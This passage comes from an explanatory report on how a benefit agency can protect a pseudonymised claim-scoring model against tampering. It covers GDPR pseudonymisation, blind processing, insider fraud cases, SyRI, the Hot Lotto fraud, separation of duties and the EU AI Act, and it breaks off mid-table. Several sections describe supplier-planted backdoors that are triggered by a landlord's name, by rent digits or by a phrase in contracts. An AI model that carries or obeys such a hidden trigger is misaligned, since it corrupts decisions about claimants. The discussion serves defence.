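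The guidelines on pseudonymisation appeared eight months before the ruling. They treat data as personal if somebody could identify people with additional information, even if whoever holds the data doesn't have that information. The Court and the newer guidelines give more weight to whether each recipient can realistically identify people. Stalla-Bourdillon had argued before the ruling that the EDPB's approach was compatible with a full assessment of the recipient's situation, but a final version of the pseudonymisation guidelines would need to settle the point.

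The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether a file is anonymous. No record should have a unique combination of details, nobody should be able to link a record to data about the same person elsewhere, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the file. A file that meets all three is anonymous, but one that fails any of them needs further analysis, because a unique record doesn't always identify a person. The agency's test set would fail the first criterion if even one claimant had a unique combination of rent, income and months at an address. These guidelines are also a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026.

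The definition of personal data may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't realistically identify the person. A later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal data for that organisation. This definition is narrower than the EDPB's view of onward transfers. In July 2026 the law firm SKW Schwarz wrote that talks on the GDPR changes were still under way and that they "focus (or have focused)" on the concept of personal data, so it is unclear whether the new definition will be adopted.

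The outcome matters most to researchers and other independent recipients. The agency can identify its claimants, so its pseudonymised records would remain personal data under the Commission's proposal. Ms Brandt would therefore keep her right to see her records and have mistakes corrected.

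## What pseudonymisation does for the integrity of a decision

Pseudonymisation mainly protects confidentiality, but it can also help prevent tampering, because someone who wants to favour or harm a particular person first has to find that person's case. It doesn't show whether anybody has changed a record. If an administrator raises the income in record P-58213 from 1,500 to 1,800, the pseudonym stays the same and the record looks as genuine as before.

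### The argument for blind processing

If the officials who decide the 50,000 claims below the threshold see pseudonyms instead of names, an official who wants to help a cousin or hurt a neighbour can't tell which claim to approve or refuse. The official could still decide a claim wrongly on purpose, but it would probably be a stranger's, so there would be little reason to take the risk.

Removing names can also disable a backdoor in a model. The landlord's name triggers the supplier's hidden bonus, so if the software removes the name before it reaches the model, the model scores the claim like any other. Removing the name is safer than replacing it with a pseudonym. If the landlord appears as L-402 in every claim, a supplier who learns this can make L-402 the trigger.

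Pseudonymisation can cover only some of the steps in handling a claim. The software needs Ms Brandt's identity to fetch her tax record, and again to pay her and write to her. Somebody who edits her entry at the tax office or her bank account in the payment system sees her real name. The steps in between (computing the features, scoring the claim, applying the threshold and any review by an official) can be done without it.

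### A caseworker, an administrator and a supplier

Suppose the tenant in claim F, who has an income of 2,000, a rent of 600 and a score of 60, has a friend who is a caseworker at the agency. About 200 claims a day go to officials. If 20 officials share them at random and none can look up other cases, the friend has a 1 in 20 chance of receiving claim F. The pseudonym is meant to stop the friend from recognising the claim, but the tenant can phone the friend and give the rent and income to identify it. If the agency lets officials search its files by rent, the friend can find the claim even when it goes to another official.

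Corrupt officials often have accomplices who can tell them which cases to favour. According to the IRS's *State contractor sentenced in $3 million unemployment fraud scheme*, a contractor who reviewed unemployment claims in Michigan took bribes and released more than 700 fraudulent claims between April and June 2020, which cost about $3.8 million. Her accomplices filed false claims every day and kept in touch with her by phone and text message, so they could have sent her claim numbers as easily as names. An agency that gives applicants a numbered receipt should therefore show its officials a different number.

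Hiding names also fails if the official can pay someone who is allowed to see them. In another Michigan case, an employee closed fraud alerts, uploaded false documents and paid at least one colleague to alter claims (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, *Former State Employee and Co-Conspirator Sentenced for Stealing Unemployment Insurance Benefits*).

The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Former Employee of Maryland State Contractor Pleads Guilty to Unemployment Benefits Fraud* (2026) describes an insider who took over claims by replacing the claimants' names and email addresses with her own. She also charged other people between about $500 and $8,000 a claim to get theirs through. Pseudonyms would not have protected the claimants whose claims she took over, because she could use anyone's claim. Keeping names and payment details in a separate system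 that she couldn't edit would have made the theft much harder, and pseudonymisation already requires a separation of this kind.

It is harder to hide claimants' identities from a database administrator. If the administrator also runs the server with the lookup table, the pseudonyms offer no protection. Even without the table, an administrator who knows Ms Brandt's rent and how many months she has lived at her address can search for that combination, just as her landlord could. If one claim in 5,000 has both values and the administrator also knows which day she applied, there is about an 85% chance that none of that day's other 799 claims matches.

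An administrator who doesn't mind harming strangers can alter every record that fits. They don't need to identify anyone to raise the threshold to 75 for everybody.

The supplier doesn't need to see any claims, but it needs a trigger that still works after names are removed. In the loan example by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trigger was in the last digits of the amount. A landlord could activate a similar trigger by setting the rent at 901.37. The agency can't delete the rent, because the formula uses it, but it can round it to the nearest 10. This would erase the signal in the last digits and alter few outcomes, since it changes the score by less than 0.2 points for a tenant with Ms Brandt's income. The supplier could still build a trigger from a rare combination of other details.

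The payslips and rental contracts are full of names, which another program would have to black out before the language model reads the documents. That program would miss some. The landlord could also put an unusual phrase in every contract, and a program that looks for names would not remove it.

### Evidence from exams, journals and hiring

Few researchers have measured how hiding names affects decisions about benefits, but there is evidence from comparable settings. The most relevant comes from New York's Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate from high school. For years, teachers marked the exams of students at their own school. Honest marking should produce a smooth distribution of scores, but in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found too few scores just below each pass mark and too many just above it. They estimated that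 between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams.

In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the marking at a few central sites, and the remaining manipulation disappeared. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the opportunity to re-mark, while teachers were still marking their own school's exams. The second reform prevented teachers from marking students they "might know personally and want to help", as the Stanford Graduate School of Education put it. It also moved the work to other buildings, so it doesn't show what hiding the names alone would have achieved.

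Dee and colleagues concluded that wanting to help students was an important motive, and found little sign that pay or school ratings explained the pattern. Blind processing should work well against this favouritism, because teachers or officials who don't recognise anybody can't single out someone to help. It should work less well against bribery, because the person paying can identify the case to the official. An agency can also apply the researchers' method to its own claims. If far more claims than expected score exactly 70, applicants or staff may be adjusting the figures.

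In 20 experiments with 1,935 graders, researchers isolated the effect of knowing something about a person by giving some graders irrelevant information about a student, such as ethnic background or poor earlier work. Marks differed between the groups by 0.36 standard deviations on average. In an exam with a standard deviation of ten points, that is 3.6 points, enough to take a score of 67 past a threshold of 70.

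Academic journals have tested blind review for longer, with less clear results. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* cites a study of medical grants in Sweden, which found that applicants with personal ties to the committee were about 15% more successful, though some of them may also have had stronger proposals. The article itself found no evidence that hiding authors' names had increased the share of women published in the journal *Behavioral Ecology*.

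*Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* compared 1,515 submissions whose authors were hidden from reviewers with 26,856 whose authors were visible. The rejection rate was between 6 and 20 percentage points higher for the hidden submissions. Reviewers may have been favouring well-known names when they could see them, but the hidden papers may also have been weaker. At the 25 journals studied by McGillivray and De Ranieri (2018) in *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model*, authors chose whether to be anonymous, and those from less prestigious institutions chose it more often. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of blinding from the differences between the authors.

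Hiding authors' names doesn't seem to make reviewers less willing to review. After the Finnish Medical Journal began doing this, 66% of its invitations led to a review, compared with 67% before, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*.

A randomised trial in France is the clearest warning that removing names can harm minority candidates. The French public employment service sent some employers ordinary résumés and others résumés without names. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon found in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* that employers became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the names were removed. In the evaluators' 2011 report, about one in ten of these candidates got an interview with a named résumé and about one in 22 with an anonymous one.

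The employers had volunteered for the trial, and employers who volunteer may already treat minority candidates well. Behaghel and colleagues also suggest that employers who knew a candidate's background had made allowances for weak points such as a gap in employment. The anonymous résumé still showed the gap but hid the reason to excuse it. Likewise, a benefit official may excuse a late form from a refugee who has just arrived, but refuse the same form when the refugee is identified only as P-58213. The agency can avoid some of these refusals by including relevant circumstances in the pseudonymised record, although each added detail makes the claimant easier to identify.

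### SyRI: pseudonyms in front of a secret model

The Netherlands used pseudonymisation in SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a government risk model that searched for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. A court examined whether the safeguards were good enough. Municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and inspectorates could form a group and ask the social affairs minister to run the system on their combined records. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance.

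The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a project worked:

1. The group sent its files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities.
2. The foundation combined the files and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes. It kept a key file that linked each code to a person, company or address.
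3. It ran the risk model on the coded records. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged every case that reached a fixed cut-off.
4. The foundation used the key file to restore the identities in the flagged cases and sent these to the minister, without the key file. It had to destroy its remaining files within four weeks.
5. A unit of the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate examined the flagged cases under their real identities and decided which deserved investigation. The minister then sent risk reports to the bodies concerned.

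People covered by a risk report were not automatically told about it, though the report could stay in a register for two years. They could ask to see the register, but they had to know that they could.

Civil rights groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The State listed the pseudonymisation among its safeguards, along with the separate analysis unit, time limits and duties of confidentiality. On 5 February 2020 the court found these safeguards insufficient. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and didn't object to pseudonymisation itself, but it found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", which breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

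The State kept the model and its warning signs secret so that people couldn't adjust their behaviour. The court therefore couldn't check how the model worked, or whether it linked people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. The human check in step 5 didn't satisfy the court either, because the method for the final selection was also secret. The body that advised the minister on projects consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and the court couldn't tell whether the inspectorate kept its own units properly apart.

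The court declared that the legal basis for SyRI had no binding effect. It didn't order the State to reveal the models it had used or to destroy the data. In April 2020 the State announced that it would not appeal, as ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* records.

SyRI's design is a useful test of the argument for blind processing, although the case was about privacy and nobody had shown that anyone tampered with the system. The foundation held both the coded records and the key file, so the codes could hide identities from its own staff only if it separated the two internally. The inspectors, whose judgement decided who ended up in a risk report, saw real identities throughout. The pseudonyms also did not protect groups. By the time of the hearing, the State had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts, and choosing a district doesn't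 require anyone's name. If somebody had lowered the cut-off, more people would have become suspects, and no outsider could have compared the altered model with the approved one.

### Records linked to the wrong person

Pseudonymisation can also lead to wrong decisions without any tampering. To give a person the same pseudonym in two files, an agency first has to recognise that both records belong to that person. It may mistakenly link records of different people or fail to link records of the same person. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* calls such errors inevitable, because people move, change their surnames and make typing mistakes. One of its examples is a living person linked to somebody else's death record, an error that could stop a pension if it happened at a benefit agency.

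*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) measured how often this happens. English hospital statistics use an algorithm that gives the same pseudonym to records that appear to belong to one patient. The records must agree on sex, date of birth and either NHS number (the patient's health service number) or postcode, with further conditions in some cases. The researchers ran the algorithm on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units, for which a separate, carefully checked register showed who each patient was.

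| True situation | Admissions | Algorithm was right | Algorithm was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had been admitted before | 88,596 | 84,987 | 3,609 missed matches (4.1%) |
| The patient had not been admitted before | 77,810 | 77,634 | 176 false matches (0.2%) |

The odds of at least one missed match were about 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and the odds of a false match were about four times as high. Most false matches involved a missing NHS number, and only 58.5% of the records had a valid one. A country where every claimant has a checked identity number should therefore have fewer errors. But Hagger-Johnson and colleagues warn that the real hospital statistics may contain more errors than the register, because hospital data is checked less carefully.

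If the housing-benefit agency had the same error rates, and half of its 200,000 yearly claims came from people with earlier records, it would miss about 4,100 of those records and attach a stranger's record to about 200 new claimants. If it attached the record of a stranger who earns 1,800 to Ms Brandt's claim, her score of 54 and her file would look the same as if somebody had forged her tax record.

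Errors can also cluster. Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* that data quality can vary between hospitals. Likewise, one careless local office could produce most of a benefit agency's wrong links, which would be a reason to check offices separately.

Pseudonyms make these mistakes harder to spot. A clerk who sees two records for a Ms Brandt at the same address, with birth dates one day apart, will suspect a typing error. If the agency makes pseudonyms with a keyed hash, one wrong digit produces a completely different pseudonym, so nothing in the two records suggests a connection. Researchers often receive the data without the names and numbers used to link it, while the people who link it don't see the rest of the record. *GUILD*, a set of guidelines on linking data, warns that this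 separation can leave both groups without the information they need to judge the errors.

The agency should therefore correct identifiers before it creates pseudonyms. It can reject identity numbers with a wrong check digit and ask the service that creates the pseudonyms to review doubtful matches. That service should also report its error rates separately for different groups of claimants, since some groups can have a much higher rate than an average of 4%.

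### Lost keys, swapped rows and appeals

The lookup table or key is a new target for tampering. Suppose P-58213 stands for Ms Brandt and P-90467 for the tenant in claim F. An intruder who swaps their two rows in the table after scoring sends her approval to the other tenant and puts her claim in the queue. The model, the features and the scores are all correct, and a nightly rerun of the pseudonymised claims would give the same results. A keyed hash is safer against this swap, because the agency can recompute the pseudonym from her identity number and see that it doesn't match the one recorded for her.

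Losing the table would be worse. If a ransomware attack destroyed it, the agency would have thousands of decisions and no way to tell whom to pay. If the agency used a keyed hash instead and lost the key, it couldn't link new claims to old ones. The agency should keep an offline backup of the table or key, controlled by people who don't have the pseudonymised records, although each backup is another copy that a thief could use to identify people.

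Officials who work with pseudonyms also can't catch mistakes by simply phoning the claimant. They have to go through the team that holds the table, like the quality-control staff in the EDPB's medical app example. This works for occasional questions. But if officials at the housing-benefit agency had a question about one claim in ten, the team would have to handle 20 requests a day, and there would be pressure to give the officials direct access to the table.

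An appeal requires the reverse lookup, from name to pseudonym. Ms Brandt asks about her claim under her own name, and somebody has to find P-58213 and everything decided under it. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, people keep their right to see pseudonymised data about them unless the organisation can show that it can't identify them. A public body shouldn't use that exception for decisions it has to defend. If it destroys the key too early, a claimant can't prove that a wrong record belongs to her, and an intruder's change may become impossible to correct.

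### How signed records compare

Digital signatures and logs with an outside copy protect integrity directly. They can reveal an edit that pseudonymisation would not, although they don't hide anything from an insider.

| Tampering | Blind processing | Signed records and an outside log |
|---|---|---|
| An official approves a friend's claim without good reason | Makes the friend's claim harder to find | Show who approved it, but the record is validly signed |
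| An administrator changes one stored income | Makes the right record harder to find | Reveal the change |
| An administrator raises the threshold for everybody | No effect | Reveal the change |
| The supplier builds in a bonus for a landlord's name | Prevents it if the name never reaches the model | No effect if the bonus was there before approval |
| The supplier uses the last digits of the rent as the trigger | No effect, unless the agency rounds rents | No effect if the trigger was there before approval |
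| An intruder swaps two people's pseudonyms | Creates this risk | Reveal the swap if the agency signs the table |

Blind processing is most useful for the case in the first row. An official who has permission to decide claims can favour a friend without altering any files, so there is no unauthorised change for a signature or hash to reveal. In most of the other rows, signatures and logs give an agency more protection. If it can't introduce them and blind processing at the same time, it should start with signatures and logs, then hide names from the officials who decide claims by hand.

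Replacing Ms Brandt's name with P-58213 breaks the tax office's signature on her entry. The service that creates the pseudonyms should therefore check that signature before replacing the name, then sign the pseudonymised copy and log a hash of each version combined with a random number. An auditor permitted to see both versions can then confirm that the service changed only the identifying details and that her income is still 1,500.

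## Divided duties, legal requirements and codes of conduct

Signatures, logs and pseudonyms depend on keys and access rights that a public body has to give to somebody. A person who holds too many of them can both change a decision and approve the change. Eddie Tipton, the lottery employee whom an Iowa court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2015, was in that position.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

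Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplies equipment and services to dozens of American lotteries. He wrote the software for the computers that drew the winning numbers. He also reviewed the security of games in nearly three dozen states, according to Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught*.

Normally, the computer took a Geiger counter's reading of radiation in the surrounding air, which nobody can predict, and fed it into a formula that produced the numbers. Tipton replaced one of the program's files. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the new version bypassed the reading only after 8 p.m. on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, if that day was a Wednesday or a Saturday. It then calculated the formula's starting values from facts Tipton knew,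 such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game.

This left a few hundred possible results instead of millions. In Wisconsin's Megabucks game, players choose six numbers from 49, which gives 13,983,816 combinations. Somebody who knows the result will be one of 300 can buy 300 tickets and be sure of the jackpot. On the night before a Colorado drawing in November 2005, Tipton ran the program repeatedly on a test computer and wrote the results on a legal pad. His brother Tommy played them and won $568,990.

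In December 2007 Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes won a $2 million Megabucks jackpot with numbers from index cards that Tipton had given him. Three later Megabucks drawings also met the conditions. Before the last of them, in December 2010, Rhodes had second thoughts and played only some of the numbers on his cards, skipping the winning combination.

Tipton's file was a backdoor triggered by the date. Megabucks held about 314 drawings between the first rigged one and the last, and the file altered four of them. Someone testing the machine at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of meeting all the conditions, and even then the six numbers would have looked like any others.

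### Why certification missed the file

Outside experts examined the association's software before lotteries used it, but the file on Wisconsin's machines differed from the one the association had sent the experts. In *Hacking Lottery Machines*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) pointed out that somebody had altered the machine after its audit.

Rhodes told investigators how Tipton had described the swap. Tipton compiled the software (turned his code into a program the machine could run) in front of a video camera while an external auditor watched online, but still substituted his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the genuine one. This is one accomplice's account, but it is technically plausible. A checksum is a short value used to detect accidental damage. Many common checksums have only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a programmer can match a given value by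 adjusting four bytes, but nobody knows how to do the same with SHA-256.

The association also guarded the room in Des Moines that held the Hot Lotto computer. People could enter only in pairs and on camera. At Tipton's first trial, prosecutors argued that he had loaded the code from a USB stick during a visit to this room. He later admitted that he had written it into the software years earlier, so the second person in the room would have seen no tampering.

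### How the fraud came to light

Tipton was caught because he bought a ticket himself, not because a test or audit exposed him. In December 2010 he put up his hood and bought the ticket that won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot at a shop in Des Moines. Nobody made a credible claim for 11 months. Then a Canadian lawyer phoned with the ticket's serial number, but described clothes that didn't match the shop's video. On the last possible day, a law firm claimed the prize for a trust in Belize but wouldn't say who had bought the ticket, and Iowa refused to pay.

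In 2014 investigators released the video, and several people recognised Tipton's voice, the prosecutor Rob Sand recalls in A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022). Iowa law barred the association's employees from buying tickets, so prosecutors had a case before they understood the software. A jury convicted Tipton in 2015. Two years later the state's supreme court overturned the conviction because the investigation had taken too long, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. But by then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to a larger scheme.

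The proof of that scheme came from Wisconsin. *Iowa officials relieved as seven-year saga starting with suspicious Hot Lotto ends* (Boshart, 2017) reports that Tipton had been wiping machines as investigators closed in. Wisconsin, however, had kept its old machines in locked storage. An analyst recreated the conditions of the 2007 drawing on the original machines and got the same six winning numbers. This is the same check as rerunning a benefit claim from its logged inputs, and it worked eight years later because somebody other than Tipton controlled the evidence. Tipton was sentenced to up to 25 years. Sand estimated that the lotteries had paid out $2 million to $3 million on rigged tickets.

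The most useful division of duties would have kept Tipton from compiling and installing software he had written. An independent person could have compiled the code the experts had examined and sent each lottery the SHA-256 hash of the compiled program. Lottery staff could then have checked the software on the machine against this hash before every drawing. A hash of whatever Tipton compiled on camera would have been useless, because it would have matched his altered file.

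After Tipton's arrest, the association hired a security company to audit its practices. The audit found a lack of security protocols and oversight, according to Fox Business' *Memo*. In August 2015 the Iowa Lottery's security chief, Steve Bogle, recommended immediately suspending four games. The chief executive, Terry Rich, refused, because the auditor had found no sign that anyone was exploiting the weaknesses and the lottery had already retired every machine Tipton had built. Rich's reading of the evidence was defensible, but he had both the power to suspend the games and responsibility for the lottery's income. The four games brought in $24.2 million of sales in Iowa in the 2016 fiscal year. The state then fought to keep Bogle's memo secret until a judge released it.

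### Who may do what to a model

A public body that runs a model can divide the work in a similar way. The table does this for the housing-benefit agency.

| Duty | Who has it | What they have no rights to do |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model and write its code | Developers, often a supplier's | Approve, sign or install it |
| Test and approve it | A test team, and the official in charge of housing-benefit policy | Edit the files |
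| Sign it | Two officials, who must both take part | Train or install it |
| Install it | The staff who run the servers | Sign anything |
| Hold the pseudonym key | The data protection team | Decide claims or open the pseudonymised records |
| Read the logs | Internal auditors | Write to the logs or change the model |

Suppose a developer writes a change that raises the threshold from 70 to 75 without permission. The test team compares outcomes on the 10,000 old claims and sees that 300 have changed. The policy official knows of no decision to raise the threshold and rejects the change. If the developer bribes the official, the two signers still have to find a written reason for the new version. If a server administrator edits the file directly, the signature check fails.

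The rule that every change needs two people is often called the four-eyes principle. The US government's main catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, includes it as "dual authorization" and lists separation of duties as a separate control. The principle also helps against outsiders, because an attacker with one stolen password cannot change the model alone.

How much dividing duties between two people helps against insiders depends on whether the two are independent. If one employee in 200 would take a bribe, the chance that two randomly chosen employees both would is one in 40,000. But corrupt staff don't choose partners at random. In the Michigan unemployment fraud, an employee paid a colleague to alter claims. The agency can instead have software pick the reviewer at random. If one of ten reviewers is colluding with a dishonest developer, the developer still has a nine in ten chance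 of getting an honest reviewer, who may report the attempt. NIST also suggests rotating the people who authorise changes.

A more common weakness is that reviewers approve everything. After seeing 50 harmless changes in a row, they will probably read the next one quickly. The agency can measure this by occasionally submitting harmful changes of its own and counting how often reviewers catch them, as airports do by projecting images of weapons onto baggage scanner screens. A reviewer who misses four out of ten needs more time or smaller changes to review.

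Requiring approval from two accounts also doesn't guarantee that two people are involved, because an administrator who can reset a colleague's password can make a change from one account and approve it from the other. Approvals should therefore require a physical security key, and the people who issue these keys shouldn't run the scoring servers. The setting that requires two approvals needs the same protection. Otherwise, somebody could turn it off, make a change and turn it on again.

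Emergencies create pressure to skip the rule. During an attack like the one on the DWP, engineers may need to act within minutes while the second signer is asleep. It makes sense to let any one of several people stop the model but to require two to change it, because a needless stop only creates a backlog.

A small municipality with only three people in its IT office can't staff six separate duties, but it can ask a neighbouring municipality to provide the second signer and the regional audit office to read its logs. If it can keep only one separation, it should be the one between changing a model and approving the change.

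These measures don't stop a minister or agency head who can order everyone listed in the table to cooperate. But they force that person to involve more people, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist.

### Suppliers

To the state lotteries, Tipton was a supplier's employee. Wisconsin bought its machines from the association, gave him remote access to service them and dealt with him about updates. Wisconsin's own staff did not help write or compile the software.

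Suppliers often offer to train, test, install and maintain a model as one package, which is cheaper but gives one company all these duties. The agency should do at least the final test and the signing itself. It should also keep its test claims secret, because a supplier that has seen them can build a model that performs well on exactly those claims. For maintenance, the agency can open remote access for a single session, record the session and close the access afterwards.

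Repeating the supplier's work is a better check than watching it, because an auditor watched Tipton compile his software and still missed the tampering. If the supplier hands over its source code, another company can compile it, and with suitable tools both should get files with the same hash. The agency can also retrain its scoring model, since a formula with four weights takes seconds to fit. With the same data, settings and random numbers, it should get the same weights. It can't do this with a language model of 30 billion weights, so there it depends on the supplier's internal controls and on tests that a careful attacker can evade.

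The contract should require the supplier to divide duties among its own staff and to let the agency's auditors check that it does. It should also require the supplier to report any unauthorised change, even one it has already reversed.

### What the GDPR requires

European law sets general security duties and leaves organisations to decide most of the details. The principle of "integrity and confidentiality" in Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised processing and accidental loss, destruction or damage. Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, taking into account their cost and the state of the art. Examples in the article include pseudonymisation, encryption, maintaining the integrity of systems and regular testing.

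If an administrator raises Ms Brandt's recorded income from 1,500 to 1,800, this is a personal data breach, because the definition in Article 4 includes unlawful alteration. The agency has 72 hours after discovering it to tell the data protection authority, unless the change is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

The position is less clear if somebody changes the threshold. Neither the threshold of 75 nor the four weights are personal data. The altered threshold produces wrong decisions about identifiable people, so a regulator could treat the change as a failure to secure the processing. However, the GDPR contains no explicit duty to protect a model.

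Article 22 limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A benefit agency can make such decisions if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Under Recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the articles, these safeguards should include human intervention, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. The agency should also take measures to correct factors that make data inaccurate and to minimise the risk of errors. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

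The software grants 150,000 claims a year without an official's involvement, so Article 22 clearly covers those. It may also cover some of the 50,000 that officials decide. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. An official who nearly always refuses claims that score below 60 is probably drawing strongly on the score. An appeal to a human then helps only if that person looks at the evidence afresh.

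### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which under Annex III include those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Article 15(5) requires such systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must also address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

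The phrase "third parties" fits an outside attacker better than someone like Tipton, who worked for the supplier and was authorised to work on the software. The wording on poisoning is not limited to third parties, so a court could read the article as covering insiders too. The safer course for a supplier is to assume that it does.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and users must keep these logs for at least six months. That minimum is low for benefit decisions, because a log entry from March could be deleted by October, while an appeal is still pending, unless another law requires the agency to keep it longer. The article doesn't require logs to show later edits, so an ordinary file that an administrator can rewrite might satisfy it.

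When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm the match before the user acts on it. For benefits systems, it requires human oversight but doesn't specify how many people. Providers must also document who is responsible for what, but they don't have to assign the duties to different people.

Public bodies that use these systems must follow the provider's instructions, check that input data is relevant, monitor the system and suspend it when necessary. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, they must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025, *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*). An agency that builds its own model takes on the provider's duties as well.

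These rules don't yet apply. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus or Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, listed in Annex III | A model that assesses benefit claims | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
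| Part of a regulated product | Software in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the Act's 2024 text, these systems must comply only after a significant change to their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that bought a model in 2025 could therefore run it for years before Article 15 applies. It can avoid the wait by including the same requirements in its next contract.

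Some government models will fall outside these rules. A city might use a model to choose which restaurants to inspect, and an insider could alter it to spare a friend's restaurant, but Annex III doesn't list food inspections. The Act lets some listed systems escape the high-risk duties if their actual use is harmless, but doesn't extend those duties to unlisted systems whose use has severe consequences, an asymmetry that Kastanas and Pavlidis criticise. The Act also doesn't cover rules that people wrote entirely by hand. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some simple statistical predictors as well, so even the agency's four-weight formula might fall outside the Act.

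### Finland's rules for automated decisions

Finland has gone further than the EU in prescribing how an authority must control automated decisions. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a case automatically only if no part of the case needs individual judgement or a person has already made that judgement. The system must follow rules that officials drew up in advance. Claimants who don't get everything they asked for must also be able to request a review for free.

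Finland's Information Management Act also requires the authority to document the rules and who is responsible for them, test the system before use, make a formal decision to put it into service and monitor it for errors afterwards. Like the housing-benefit agency's approval document, the formal decision provides an official version to compare the system with if somebody later changes it, and a named official to ask.

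The drafters intended to allow rule-based automation, and trained weights are hard to describe as rules that officials drew up. Finland would therefore probably not allow the agency's model to grant 150,000 claims by itself. Restricting automation to written rules gives up some flexibility, but it makes tampering much easier to find because an official can read every rule. A legal study for the Nordic Council of Ministers described Finland as far advanced on liability for automated decisions and suggested that it share its experience with its neighbours.

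### What a breach costs a public body

A company that breaks the security rules in Article 32 of the GDPR risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum is twice that for breaches of Articles 5 and 22. For high-risk systems, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But both laws let each country decide whether its public authorities can be fined, and Germany and Finland generally exempt theirs from GDPR fines.

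One argument for the exemption is that a fine on a benefit agency moves public money from one budget to another and might delay the claims of the people it is meant to protect. Data protection authorities can still order an agency to stop using a system, which hurts more than a fine if the agency has to find officials to handle 600 extra claims a day. Claimants can also sue for compensation. Still, a supplier has a clearer financial reason to obey these laws than its public customer, and much of the pressure on the agency has to come from auditors, courts and rules of conduct.

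### Four kinds of code

A code of conduct can fill in details that a law leaves open. The name covers documents with very different force.

Under Article 40 of the GDPR, an industry association can write a code that explains how its members will comply, and a data protection authority can approve it. Article 41 provides for an independent body to monitor compliance with the code. The Belgian authority approved one such code, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, in May 2021. Its monitoring body, a company called SCOPE Europe, checks the cloud services that providers have declared under the code, repeats the check every year and handles complaints. It can suspend or exclude a provider, and must tell the authority when it does. SCOPE Europe depends on fees from the industry it monitors, which is a reason for caution, though the authority can withdraw its accreditation. Article 41 doesn't apply to public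 authorities, so a benefit agency can't join such a scheme for its own processing, but it can choose a cloud provider that has joined one.

Article 95 of the AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. The city with the restaurant model could promise to keep logs and test for tampering as if Annex III listed the model, but no regulator would check whether it kept this promise. The better-known code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is based on a different article, and developers of large language models can use that code to show that they meet legal duties.

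Technical codes of practice set out what engineers should do. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, with 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Its provisions for developers include tracking and protecting their models, data and prompts, and releasing hashes so that customers can verify what they receive. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a version as a technical specification in April 2025 and has since made it a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary, but its requirements are specific enough for an assessor to check.

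Conduct rules for officials apply to people. The UK's Civil Service Code requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and it forms part of each civil servant's terms of employment. An official who approves a friend's claim without good reason breaches the Code.

| Kind of code | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
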